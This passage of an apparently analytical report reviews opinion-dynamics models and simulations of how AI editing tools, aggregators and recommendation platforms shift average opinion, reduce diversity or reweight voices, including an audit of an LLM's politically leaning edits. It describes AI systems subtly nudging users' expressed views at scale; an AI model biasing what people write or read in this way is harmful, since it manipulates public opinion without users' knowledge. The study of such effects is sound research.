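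The majority-of-three rule drives a large population to near-unanimity, which real populations rarely reach. Adding stubbornness makes the model more realistic. If people return to their starting position with probability 0.3 in each round, a 60% majority grows to 82% without an AI. It grows to 79% when the AI's bias is p = 2%, but falls to 44% when p = 6%. The 2% bias shifts the result by 3.4 percentage points, close to the 2.7 points under copying with the same stubbornness. The 6% bias shifts it by about 38 points, compared with about 7 under copying. With moderate stubbornness, the choice between these two rules therefore matters much more when the AI's bias is larger.

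### How many people each person hears

The theorems of Cruciani and colleagues assume a dense network, in which the number of people each person hears grows faster than the logarithm of the population. In such a network, the mix of opinions each person hears is close to what the equations predict. The researchers left sparser networks as an open problem.

*Biased Opinion Dynamics* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2020) studies density directly. One randomly chosen person updates at each step. With probability α they adopt the favoured position, and otherwise they follow either the voter rule or the majority of everyone they hear. Everyone starts with the other position. The bias acts on people instead of messages, but Cruciani and colleagues show that this makes no difference under copying and leaves the threshold unchanged under k-majority.

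On any network, with the voter rule, the favoured position takes over in at most about (2/α) × n × ln n individual updates, where n is the number of people. If we count n updates as a round, 10,000 people with α = 2% need at most about 920 rounds.

With the majority rule, the time grows exponentially with the smallest number of neighbours anyone has. If all 10,000 people have at least 200 neighbours, the lower bound on the average time is about 37,000 rounds. With at least 300 neighbours each, it is about 170 billion. For the favoured position to start spreading, more than half of someone's neighbours must happen to hold it at the same time, which is extremely unlikely when that person has many neighbours.

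A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, offers no such protection. When the neighbours disagree, the person tosses a coin, so the probability of adopting each position equals its share among the neighbours. This is the same as the voter rule, so the favoured position takes over just as quickly. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also find that takeover is fairly quick in a population of small separate groups, even if everyone within a group knows everyone else. A close-knit group therefore protects its members' position for long only if it is also large.

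The coin toss also matters in other networks. Cruciani and colleagues prove that, when a coin toss settles ties, the k-majority rule with an even k is equivalent to the rule with k − 1, so consulting two people has the same effect as copying one. If people instead keep the old position whenever the two messages disagree, the threshold in a large population where everyone can hear everyone rises from zero to 50%, because one message in favour of the old position is then enough.

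Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues (2025), in *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases*, studied this cautious rule on sparse random networks where one person can listen to another who doesn't listen back, as with followers and the accounts they follow. Everyone starts with the old position. The researchers proved that a sharp threshold still exists, although each person hears only a limited number of others. Its value depends on how many people each person listens to, with more weight given to those who have larger audiences. Consulting several people therefore gives protection even in a sparse network, if people keep their position when those they consult are split.

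### People who lean towards one position

An AI might also make readers more willing to accept one side without changing what anyone else says. Biased voter models describe this situation. In *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*, Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020) assume that people who hold the preferred position reconsider it less often than others reconsider theirs. When they do reconsider, they still copy a random person.

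The bias makes agreement under copying much faster, because the time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of the population instead of in proportion to it. Suppose 40% of people start in favour and reconsider 2% less often than the rest. According to the paper's formulas, a population of 10,000 takes about 480 rounds to agree, compared with 6,700 without the bias. A population of a million takes about 710 rounds instead of 670,000.

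Under the majority rule, a bias of this size has little effect by itself. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that the preferred position almost certainly wins if its starting share is above a threshold and almost certainly loses if it is below. When people adopt the majority position among themselves and two others, a 2% bias lowers the threshold only from 50% to 49.5%. For the preferred position to win from a starting share of 40%, its supporters would have to reconsider a third less often than its opponents.

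*Biased-voter model* (Czaplicka, Charalambous and colleagues, 2022) makes only some of the population biased, which resembles partial adoption of an AI. Everyone copies, but a share γ of people are slightly more willing to copy the preferred position than the other one, where v is the strength of this preference. The time to agreement is proportional to ln(N)/(γv), where N is the population size, so halving the number of biased people doubles the time.

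The preferred side doesn't always win, because chance can overwhelm the bias in a small population. If 40% of people start on the preferred side, 10% are biased and v is 2%, the researchers' formula gives the preferred side a 45% chance of winning in a population of 100. The chance is 81% with 1,000 people and almost 100% with 10,000. Without bias, it would be 40% in each case. Biased people have more effect when they have many links to one another and unbiased people have few, even if the total number of links stays the same.

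Biased copying can't revive the preferred position once its last supporter gives it up, because nobody is left to copy. An AI that flips messages can create supporters where there were none. *Bounds on the Voter Model in Dynamic Networks* (2016) shows that the fast, logarithmic-time takeover depends on starting with a number of supporters at least proportional to the logarithm of the population. With only a few, the preferred position may die out by chance before it spreads.

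### Messages that pass through many hands

When people copy each other's positions, a person's current position has passed through a chain of other people, with a chance of error at each link. Retold news passes through the same kind of chain, even if nobody changes their mind. AI systems could lengthen the chain by summarising posts that other AI systems have already rewritten.

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, model a message that passes along a chain of people. The message is about a question whose true answer is either 0 or 1. At each step, a 0 turns into a 1 with probability μ₀₁, and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability μ₁₀. The researchers don't specify the cause of these changes, which could be a misunderstanding, a deliberate distortion or a technical fault.

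After enough steps, the probability that a message reads 1 depends only on the two flip rates:

long-run share of 1s = μ₀₁ / (μ₀₁ + μ₁₀)

Each step multiplies the influence of the original message by M = 1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀. After t steps, the probability that a message reads 1 is higher by Mᵗ if it began as 1 than if it began as 0.

Suppose an AI at every link turns 2% of "against" messages into "in favour" and 0.5% of "in favour" messages into "against". The long-run share in favour is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 80%, whatever people originally wrote.

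| Number of relays | Reads "in favour" if originally against | Reads "in favour" if originally in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| 200 | 79.5% | 80.1% |

A reader who receives one message after 200 relays learns almost nothing from it. Many independent chains could still reveal the original message, because the two percentages aren't identical. Jackson and colleagues show that a rational reader who knows the flip rates exactly can learn the truth if the number of chains grows faster than 1/M²ᵗ. In this example, 1/M²ᵗ is about 160 for 100 relays and 25,000 for 200. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and they assume that everyone passes the message on. If people sometimes don't, the reader needs many more chains.

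### Can readers discount the bias?

An obvious objection to all of these models is that people will learn to allow for the AI's influence. If everyone knows that an "improve" button makes posts sound more favourable, they can discount the enthusiasm.

Dividing by 1 − p works well as a correction for a single edit. In the first round of the binary test case, 58.8% of messages arrive as "against". A reader who knows that p is 2% can divide by 0.98 and recover the true 60%. A reader who thinks p is 1% or 3% gets 59.4% or 60.6%, which is close enough for most purposes.

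Jackson and colleagues prove that, in the limit of long chains, a reader who is even slightly unsure of the ratio between the two flip rates learns nothing, even from an unlimited number of independent sources. If most messages are in favour, the reader can't tell whether the sources were in favour or the chain is a little more biased than they thought, no matter how many messages they receive.

The example with 2% and 0.5% errors shows how precisely the reader would have to know the error rates. If the sources are in favour, 81.6% of messages are in favour after 100 relays. Sources who are against would produce the same percentage if the AI flipped 2.8% of opposing messages at each relay instead of 2%. After 200 relays, a rate of 2.07% would make the two cases look the same. After ten relays, the rate would have to be nearly 30%, which a reader could probably rule out.

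Readers are unlikely to know the rates as precisely as long chains require. In the editing audit, the percentage of posts that changed sides varied widely between topics and models, and readers usually can't tell which model edited a post, or whether any did. The theorem also makes learning easier by assuming that readers are perfectly rational and have independent chains of known length. Jackson and colleagues point out that errors correlated across messages would make learning even harder. Such errors seem likely when one model edits much of what people read.

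How much this matters depends on how long real chains are. An earlier paper, *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2020), cites studies of internet chain letters that travelled a median distance of over 100 links, and of memes that typically travelled dozens. People changed the text of one meme in some way in about 11% of reposts. They presumably reversed its meaning much less often, but reversals do occur. For example, a tweet about a "street style shooting" in London's Oxford Circus, where a crew was filming a commercial, turned within minutes into a warning to stay safe.

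Chain letters and viral memes are extreme cases, and most political posts probably reach their readers after far fewer relays. The impossibility result doesn't apply to short chains. It also doesn't apply to readers who can see how far each message has travelled, because they could estimate the flip rates by comparing near and distant messages. The 2020 paper proposes that platforms limit how many times people can forward a message or, failing that, how many people they can forward it to, as WhatsApp has done. A link to the original post would also help, since it lets a reader skip the chain.

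Under the majority rule, someone who compares three messages before passing anything on removes many errors before they accumulate, without needing to know the flip rates. In the chains that Jackson and colleagues study, nobody compares messages until the end, when most of the original information may already be gone. Checking at every step is therefore a better defence than discounting at the end, provided the bias is below the threshold and the messages don't all contain the same error.

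## Intermediaries that retrain on the opinions they influence

In every model so far, the AI's lean stays the same from the first round to the last. Real developers replace their AI models every few months and train the new ones partly on recent writing, including posts edited by older models and posts by people who had read those posts. The AI's lean can therefore respond to the shift it causes. Whether retraining dampens or strengthens the shift depends mostly on whether the lean is an accident of one AI model or comes from the way developers train all of them.

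### What happens to the lean

We can see the difference by adding one equation to the test case. The neutral point still starts at 0.9, but in each round it moves towards the population's current average, x̄(t):

ν(t+1) = ρ·ν(t) + (1 − ρ)·x̄(t)

ρ is the share of the old model kept in each update, so a low ρ means fast retraining. With a stubbornness of 0.3 and ρ = 0.9, the average opinion rises by 0.025 in the first five rounds and then falls back to 0.45. The neutral point drifts towards the population's opinions, so people's starting opinions are now the only fixed thing in the model.

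But suppose each round of training restores the lean, perhaps because developers keep rewarding the same enthusiastic style. The AI's target is then always 0.45 above the current average, capped at 1. The table gives the long-run shift in each case, with ρ = 0.9.

| Stubbornness λ | No retraining | Retraining on opinions alone | Retraining that restores the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.042 |
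| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.129 | 0.550 |

Retraining on opinions alone eliminates the shift if people are at all stubborn. If they aren't, the shift depends on speed, ranging from 0.033 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.36 at ρ = 0.99. Retraining that restores the lean produces a somewhat larger shift than a fixed AI would, because the neutral point keeps moving away as people approach it.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) derives a general version of this result. In the simplest case, each new model equals a fixed signal plus k times the previous model. If k is 0.8, only 11% of the first model's peculiarities remain after ten retrainings, but the signal's contribution to the model eventually grows to five times its original size. If k is 1 or more, that contribution grows without limit, but developers can restore convergence by shrinking each model's predictions. Hardt has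 in mind useful signals, such as the quality of a video, but the same arithmetic applies to a political lean that returns with every training run.

The editing audit suggests that much of the lean does return, because models from different developers have leans too similar to be an accident of one model.

Errors can also grow because of how people share them. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track the average distance between people's beliefs and the truth while an AI retrains on those beliefs. Without any filtering of AI content, their equations imply that errors die out if

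(1 − v)·[(1 − μ)·A + μ] < 1

where v is the share of the error that people correct in each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and A is the factor by which social sharing multiplies errors. If people correct 10% of errors and get 20% of their information from AI, errors grow once A exceeds about 1.14. In the averaging models A is 1, so the condition always holds when people correct anything. The danger in this model therefore comes from virality combined with retraining, and retraining alone wouldn't cause it.

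### An aggregator that trains on beliefs

The AI studied by Acemoglu and colleagues in their 2026 paper is an aggregator, which has no lean of its own and only gives people a blend of their own beliefs. In the notation used here, its output a and people's opinions follow two equations:

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·[α₁x₁(t) + … + αₙxₙ(t)]

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)·[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + βᵢ·a(t)

The training weights α₁ to αₙ sum to 1 and measure how much each person's beliefs count in the AI's data. Person i's reliance on the AI is βᵢ. The AI's first output is the weighted average of the starting opinions, and people begin to use it one round later.

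Nobody in the model is stubborn, so everyone ends up agreeing. Each person starts with an independent and equally accurate estimate of some unknown quantity, so the plain average of those estimates is the best available answer. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the value people agree on. The AI helps if it makes the gap smaller. A political issue may have no correct answer, but the plain average is still a useful benchmark because it counts everyone equally.

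The main example has a majority and a minority. Suppose the majority is twice as large and connections within a group are four times as likely as connections across groups. The majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, so the plain average is 0.667. Without an AI, everyone settles at 0.75, because the minority gives more weight to the majority's opinions than the majority gives to the minority's. The learning gap is 0.083.

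Now everyone gives the AI 20% of their attention. The table shows where opinions settle, calculated from the paper's formula.

| Majority's share of the training weight | Fast updating (ρ = 0.5) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.814 | 0.860 |
| 67%, its share of the population | 0.714 | 0.689 |
| 50% | 0.643 | 0.567 |

When the majority supplies 90% of the training weight, the AI worsens the existing imbalance at either speed. Training data in proportion to the population reduces the imbalance. When the majority supplies 50%, a fast AI still reduces the imbalance, but a slow one overcorrects and leaves a gap of 0.100, which is larger than the gap without any AI.

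Slow updating has the larger effect in every row because it preserves the AI's first output for longer. That output makes up a share β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the final opinion, which is 29% at ρ = 0.5 and 67% at ρ = 0.9. A fast aggregator mostly repeats what people already think, so a slow one is better only if its original data were good.

### Fast and slow updating

The paper's main theorem addresses a different question, though it seems to favour slow updating more strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that designers don't know how segregated the population is or how much each group relies on the AI. They ask whether any training weights would reduce the learning gap across a whole range of segregation and reliance levels. Some weights would do so when ρ is above a threshold, but practically none would when it is below. The threshold in their proof is at least 0.5.

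The proof also shows why a fast AI fails this test. In a very segregated population where only the minority uses the AI, it helps only if the majority supplies less than 17% of the training weight, since otherwise it draws the minority away from its own information. If instead only the majority uses the AI, and relies on it entirely, the AI helps only if the majority supplies more than 17%, so no choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

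This test is demanding, because real designers would know something about who uses their product. If they knew everything about the example above, a fast AI would help whenever the majority's training share was between 36% and 75%, and a slow one between 52% and 75%, so the fast AI helps over a wider range here. The theorem is a reason to retrain slowly when designers know little about their users, but it doesn't show that fast retraining does harm.

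Giving the minority extra weight in training isn't a reliable fix either. When everyone relies on the AI equally and only slightly, and the minority supplies more than half of the training weight, the AI helps only if segregation is moderate. If segregation is low, there is too little imbalance to correct, and if it is high, the groups hear too little from each other to limit the AI's overcorrection.

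### One global aggregator or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose that there are two topics and that each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. On each topic, the informed group starts at the right answer, 1, and the other group at 0. Without an AI, opinions in the example population settle at 0.75 on the majority's topic and 0.25 on the minority's.

A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so improving the result on one worsens it on the other. The two results always sum to 1. Local aggregators avoid this trade-off because each trains only on the group that knows its topic. If each group gives 30% of its attention to the aggregator for its own topic and 10% to the one for the other topic, with ρ = 0.5, opinions settle at 0.87 and 0.54, both better than without an AI. The paper proves that local aggregators always improve the results on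 both topics, as long as each group relies more on its own aggregator than the other group does. It also proves that replacing them with a global one always worsens the result on at least one topic.

Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. The model gives people who know nothing about a topic an opinion of 0 instead of no opinion, so they lower the average, and an AI that leaves them out of its data is bound to look good. The designer also has to know which group is informed. That may be easy for local hospital waiting times, but on a question like abortion, deciding whose views count as informed would introduce a bias.

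### A platform that predicts what people think

Recommendation systems create a similar loop without answering any questions. In the model of Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, a platform predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match. People then talk to one another under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, and the platform refits its predictions to the opinions they express. Each such period begins from a mixture:

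opinion at the start of the period = (1 − b)·innate opinion + b·prediction

The innate opinion never changes, and b is the platform's influence on the person.

A perfectly accurate platform can change people's opinions even though it only tells them what they already think, because its predictions describe what they thought after talking to their friends. In the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, people keep returning to an opinion that their friends haven't influenced, which keeps their opinions apart. Here they return to one that already includes some of their friends' influence, and conversation then brings them closer together again.

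In the test case, stubbornness is 0.3, everyone hears everyone equally, and the two groups start 0.5 apart. They end 0.15 apart without a platform, 0.088 apart with b = 0.5, and 0.021 apart with b = 0.9. The average stays at 0.45 throughout. Wu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens on any connected network where everyone has the same number of friends and the same susceptibilities. As b approaches 1, opinions approach complete agreement even on irregular networks, although everyone is stubborn.

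Predictions can also connect people who have never met. *How predictions drive consensus*, an ELLIS Institute Tübingen article from the same research group, gives the example of a shopper who looks at five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five then gets a recommendation for that laptop. In the model, the platform predicts that people it can't observe hold the average opinion of those it can. Someone who ignores their friends entirely can then still be influenced by them through the platform.

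### When the platform leans one way

Wu and colleagues next have the platform predict accurately for everyone except one person, for whom it always predicts the same fixed opinion. This can indirectly affect someone else who ignores the platform but talks to people who use it. They prove that this indirect effect grows the more those people follow the platform's accurate predictions, because those predictions repeat opinions that the fixed prediction has already influenced. Among 100 people who all hear one another and have a stubbornness of 0.3, the effect is 1.7 times as large when b = 0.5 for the other users as when they ignore the platform, and about 6.5 times as large when b = 0.9.

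If the platform instead adds a constant c to everyone's prediction, and influence is balanced, the average eventually shifts by c·b/(1 − b). This is the formula for a constant push in the averaging models, with 1 − b in place of stubbornness. A push of 0.018 shifts the average by 0.018 when b = 0.5 and by 0.162 when b = 0.9. People's stubbornness towards their friends no longer affects the average, because the opinion they return to has moved too.

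The researchers tested their results on 2,163 connected users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. They took each user's innate opinion from what their profile said about smoking. They compared a perfect predictor with a simple average, a linear regression and a small neural network. The platform could see 80% of the opinions. Over 30 retrainings, opinions moved close together with all four predictors. When the platform steered a random 10% of people towards an opinion of 1, someone who ignored the platform drifted further from their innate opinion with each retraining. In another test, which used the neural network, opinions sometimes diverged without a clear trend.

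The network and the opinions about smoking are real, but the response to the platform is an assumption. The researchers drew b from a distribution centred on 0.9, so the platform's prediction makes up nine-tenths of a typical person's view at the start of each period. That is a lot of influence for a recommendation feed to have on opinions about smoking. The simulations show that the theory still holds with irregular networks and imperfect predictors, but they can't establish how strong the effect would be on a real platform.

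### Shift, loss of diversity and reweighting

These models produce three effects that people often lump together as AI's influence on opinion. A **shift** changes the population's average opinion. A **loss of diversity** brings people's opinions closer together, whatever their average. **Reweighting** changes how much each person's starting opinion contributes to the outcome. It causes a shift only if the people who gain influence hold different opinions from those who lose it.

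The table shows which effects each model can produce when nobody has given the AI a political lean.

| Model | Shift | Loss of diversity | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | Yes, through reweighting | No, because people would end up agreeing anyway | Yes |
| Accurate predictions, balanced influence, same b for everyone | No | Yes, if people are stubborn | No |
| Accurate predictions, different b for different people | Yes, through reweighting | Yes, if people are stubborn | Yes |

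The last row is probably the least intuitive. Wu and colleagues give a formula for people who are not stubborn towards their friends and whose influence on one another is balanced. Everyone ends at a weighted average of the innate opinions, with weights proportional to 1 − b, so the people the platform influences least have the most influence on the result. Suppose b is 0.5 for the opponents in the test case and 0.8 for the supporters. The supporters' share of the total weight falls from 40% to 21%, and the average opinion falls from 0.45 to 0.355. The platform predicts everyone accurately and favours neither side, yet it moves the average opinion more than twice as much as the fixed, biased AI does at a stubbornness of 0.3.

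An AI without a lean can also shift opinions in a direction nobody could predict. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model people who collect noisy evidence about a fact and consult an AI that learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person told it, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly. The group becomes confident in a false answer if the number of people multiplied by two trust factors is above 1, and which false answer depends on chance in the evidence. One factor is how far the AI accepts people's claimed certainty, and the other is how far they accept the AI's. With 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for an AI with millions of users.

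Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of diversity in real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. They interpret the drops as evidence of a feedback loop. But a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what for, which would affect variety without any change in what people believe. Even if the loop caused the drops, they wouldn't show whether average opinion had moved or whose views had gained influence.

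## Simulations on real social networks with measured AI edits

The retraining models let the AI change over time, but they use invented biases and mostly simple networks. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead kept one AI fixed, fitted its bias to the edits from their audit, and ran it on the links between real social media users. Their formula for the amplification factor requires balanced influence, equal stubbornness and a linear transformation. The simulation meets none of these conditions, so it tests how much of the averaging theory still holds without them.

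### How the simulation works

The main network is from Twitter, and the researchers repeated the simulation on two others.

| | Twitter | Facebook | Google Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 81,306 | 4,039 | 107,614 |
| Links | 1,768,149 | 88,234 | 13,673,453 |
| Type of link | One-way | Mutual | One-way |
| Average number of people each user hears | 22 | 44 | 127 |
| Share of users in the largest group where everyone can reach everyone | 84% | 100% | 65% |

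All three networks consist of ego-networks, which means that someone chose certain users and collected their contacts and the links among those contacts.

The AI is gemma-3-12b-it. For each topic, the audit provides each post's scores before and after editing, and kernel regression uses these pairs of scores to estimate a transformation f. For a post that starts at 0.3, it estimates the edited score by averaging the edited scores of posts that started near 0.3, giving the nearest posts the most weight. The curve of f can have any shape, so it needn't have a single neutral point or a constant pull.

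The users are simulated, and each leans in favour with probability κ and against otherwise. Starting opinions are drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.75 for those in favour and 0.25 for those against, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each user's stubbornness is drawn from a bell curve centred on λ, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A random share φ of users are adopters. In every round, the model applies f to everything adopters write and to no one else's writing.

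In the main setting, κ is 0.4, λ is 0.3 and φ is 0.6, so the starting average is 0.45, the same as in the test case. Everyone then follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule for 100 rounds. That should be more than enough, since half of the shift in the test case happens within two rounds at this level of stubbornness. The researchers ran each simulation with 20 random seeds.

### Results by adoption, topic and population

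On abortion, the average opinion starts on the "against" side and stays there if nobody uses the AI. The AI's edits lean in favour, and the average rises with the share of adopters. The paper shows the size of the rise only in a chart. In the test case with its linear AI, the shift would be almost proportional to adoption, at 0.008 with 20% adopters, 0.024 with 60% and 0.038 with 100%.

The researchers then replaced the abortion curve with the curves for the other topics. The more the AI's edits favoured one side in the audit, the further the long-run average opinion moved towards that side. The same invented population, with 60% of people against, stands in for public opinion on everything from nuclear energy to school uniforms, so the results aren't forecasts for each topic, but they do show that a messy network doesn't cancel or reverse the bias.

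The simulations also varied stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion, comparing 60% adopters with none. The shift on abortion was always in the AI's direction and grew as people became less stubborn, as the linear theory predicts. Results were similar for other topics and on the Facebook and Google Plus networks.

The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority. This is surprising because the shift in the linear theory is proportional to the distance from the neutral point, so the population most heavily against should move furthest. Under that theory, with a stubbornness of 0.1 and 60% adopters, the test-case AI would shift a population that is 90% against by 0.107 and one that is 60% against by 0.080. The fitted curve must therefore differ from a linear rule near the middle of the scale, probably by shifting posts there more.

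### Where the factor of 8.9 comes from

In the November 2026 version of the paper, the largest shift is 8.9 times the one-off bias. An earlier version gave 9.2, the number used in press reports such as Ara's *How does AI manipulate us* (2026). The paper shows the settings behind this maximum, and the absolute shift, only in a colour chart, but we can use the linear theory to estimate how stubborn the population must have been.

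With a linear AI, the factor can't exceed (1−λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their original view in each round. This limit is 2.3 at the main setting of λ = 0.3, so a linear AI couldn't produce a factor of 8.9 there. That would require λ to be about 0.1 or less. The true requirement is probably stricter, because the researchers divide by the one-off bias that the AI would have if everybody used it, while only 60% of people do. That lowers the limit to 0.6 × (1−λ)/λ, which is 5.4 at λ = 0.1. A factor of 8.9 then requires λ to be at most 0.063.

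The fitted curves aren't linear, however, and can exceed the ceiling. One reason is that the one-off bias is the AI's effect on starting opinions, most of which are near 0.25 or 0.75, but people soon influence one another and move towards the middle. With a stubbornness of 0.1 and no AI, the two groups in the test case would end at 0.43 and 0.48. If an AI added 0.01 to posts near 0.25 and 0.75 but 0.03 to posts near the middle, the factor would roughly triple without any extra social influence.

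The ceiling assumes that the curve's slope m is at most 1, so that the AI doesn't spread opinions further apart. If m is above 1, the AI exaggerates differences, and a population that has moved up gets a stronger push in the next round. The amplification factor is still (1−λ)/[1 − m(1−λ)] while opinions stay on that part of the curve. With λ = 0.1, it is 16 at m = 1.05, compared with 9 at m = 1.

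Outside the chart, the only basis for estimating the absolute shift is Ara's report that the AI moves an individual text by "barely 2%", a figure that doesn't appear in the text of the paper. If it means 0.02 on the opinion scale, the largest shift is about 0.18. That could move a population from 0.41 to 0.59, but only if its members are barely attached to their original opinions.

### Why some opinions never settle

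Every person's opinion eventually settles if the AI is linear. With the fitted curves, all opinions settle on the Facebook network, but some users on Twitter and Google Plus keep changing theirs unless stubbornness is high enough. The average opinion settles on all three networks at every reported setting.

The mathematics partly explains this. Opinions must settle if the steepest slope of the curve, multiplied by 1 minus the lowest stubbornness in the population, is below 1. Some opinions don't settle, so the curves must have a slope above 1 somewhere. A slope above 1 also allows the amplification factor to exceed the ceiling.

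An example invented for this report shows how opinions can keep moving. Three people follow one another in a circle, so each hears only the next person. One starts at 0.75 and two at 0.25, and all have a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI exaggerates every post, turning anything below 0.5 into 0.1 and anything above 0.5 into 0.9. Someone who hears 0.9 ends the round in favour, whatever they started with, and someone who hears 0.1 ends it against. Everyone therefore takes the side that the next person held one round earlier, and the one position in favour moves around the circle forever. The average stays at 0.377 from the first round on, because one of the three is always in favour and the other two against.

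If each person hears both of the others, as with mutual Facebook friends, all three are against after one round and stay against. If stubbornness is above about 0.62, everyone stays on their original side, even in the circle. Both results match the pattern in the simulation. In a network of 80,000 people, many separate cycles like this would also mostly cancel out in the average.

The steepness could be partly an artefact of the audit's main analysis, which leaves out edited posts that changed sides. Among the remaining posts, one that started at 0.48 must end below 0.5 and one that started at 0.52 above it. If the AI also makes both more emphatic, these nearly identical posts end up far apart. A curve fitted to this selection would rise sharply around the midpoint, even if a curve fitted to all the edits would be gentler.

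### When stubbornness and AI use depend on opinions

An appendix lets two of the fixed quantities vary during the simulation. A person's stubbornness falls as what they hear gets further from their starting opinion, and adopters use the AI less as their opinions get further from the midpoint:

stubbornness = λᵢ − σ_λ × |starting opinion − average of what i hears|

probability of using the AI = 0.6 − σ_φ × |current opinion − 0.5|

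The two σ parameters set how flexible people are. Neither can be negative, and when both are zero the model is essentially the original one. A larger σ_φ means that opinionated people use the AI less, and a larger σ_λ means that people under pressure become less stubborn. Tsirtsis and colleagues report that the long-run average moves further in the AI's direction when σ_φ is larger, and less far when σ_λ is larger.

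In the test case with 60% adopters, the average ends at 0.474. Setting σ_φ to 1 lowers it to 0.471, because fewer messages pass through the AI. Setting σ_λ to 0.5 instead raises it to 0.505, because people are easier to move. Both results are the opposite of what the linear theory predicts. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the fitted curves could account for the first result.

Suppose the AI makes everyone's posts more emphatic, raising supporters' posts by 0.025 and lowering opponents' posts by 0.012. If the population is 40% supporters and 60% opponents, and 60% of each side use the AI, the average push is 0.6 × (0.4 × 0.025 − 0.6 × 0.012) = 0.0017. Opponents in this population are further from the midpoint, so they cut back more. If their use falls to 40% and supporters' use falls to 50%, the average push rises to 0.0021, because most of the people who stopped using the AI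 were opponents, whose posts it was lowering.

The second result may come from the paper's chart, which shows the average opinion rather than its difference from the average in the same population without the AI. Flexible stubbornness changes the average even when nobody uses an AI. People in the minority hear messages further from their starting views than people in the majority do, so they lose more of their stubbornness. In the test case, setting σ_λ = 0.5 alone lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.36.

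With a weak AI, this drift can hide an increase in the AI's influence. If the pull is 1% instead of 4%, the long-run shift grows from 0.006 with fixed stubbornness to 0.038 with flexible stubbornness. The average still ends lower with flexible stubbornness, at 0.40 instead of 0.456, because without the AI it would have fallen to 0.36.

This explanation works for topics on which the AI favours the minority, but not for atheism, where the AI and the majority both oppose it and flexible stubbornness should therefore move the average further in the AI's direction. Alternatively, the sentence reporting the results may have the two parameters the wrong way round, since swapping them would make both results agree with the linear theory. Running the same settings without the AI would help show which explanation is right.

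### What is measured and what is assumed

The simulation uses measured data for the links between users and for the AI's edits. It assumes the users' starting opinions, their stubbornness, the update rule and which users adopt the AI. It also assumes that adopters accept every edit. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), which announced the study, describes simulations "using real-world social network data". That is accurate for the links, but those users' actual opinions on abortion are unknown.

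Even the measured parts need interpretation. A link shows that one user follows another, but not how closely they read the other's posts, so the influence weights are also assumptions. The scores are a bigger problem because a post gets a score near 0.5 when the classifier has low confidence about which side it is on, and the model treats that score as a lukewarm opinion. A sarcastic post by a committed activist could get the same score as a post by someone undecided. Simulated opinions gather near the middle of the scale, so the results depend mainly on the middle of the curve, where the scores are the least reliable measure of opinion.

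The simulation also assigns opinions at random, although people on real networks tend to follow others who agree with them. In the linear theory with balanced influence and equal stubbornness, the placement of opinions does not affect the average shift, but with a curved transformation it does. Random placement exposes nearly everyone to a mixture of views, which draws their opinions towards the middle. Supporters and opponents in separate communities would stay closer to 0.75 and 0.25, where the AI may shift opinions more or less than it does near the middle.

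Rejected edits are easier to account for. If adopters rejected a third of edits at random, the effect would be the same as reducing adoption from 60% to 40%, and the shift in the linear test case would fall from 0.024 to 0.016. Real authors would probably reject the largest changes first, which would also alter the shape of the curve. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study with users on a real platform to measure the network-level effect.

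### Clustered and highly connected adopters

The simulation selects adopters at random, so they are spread evenly across the network. Real users of a writing tool might know one another or have unusually large audiences. The linear theory suggests that having large audiences matters more than knowing one another.

Suppose the 60% who use the AI in the test case form a community whose members hear only each other, with the same mix of opinions as everyone else. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the population's average opinion shifts by 0.023, almost the same as the 0.024 with random adopters. But the adopters shift by 0.038 and everyone else doesn't shift at all, so a gap opens between the communities. At a stubbornness of 0.05, clustering lowers the average shift from 0.141 to 0.117. The shift within a community grows less than proportionally with its share of adopters, so the population's average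 shifts most when adopters are spread out. Random adoption is therefore a slightly pessimistic assumption about the average, and it hides differences between groups.

The shift again depends on the share of attention that adopters receive. At a stubbornness of 0.3, it is 0.008 if the 60% who adopt are mostly small accounts that get 20% of everyone's attention, and 0.035 if they include most of the popular accounts and get 90%. Adopters of an "improve" button who read but don't post have no effect, however many there are. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (2026) builds an opinion model around this distinction between posters and observers.

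Older work studies which people to target. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) describes work on the Friedkin-Johnsen model that selects k people and fixes their expressed opinions at 1 to raise the sum of everyone's opinions as much as possible. Fixing an opinion is much cruder than making a small edit, but the problems are similar because both change what a person expresses without changing the opinion they started with.

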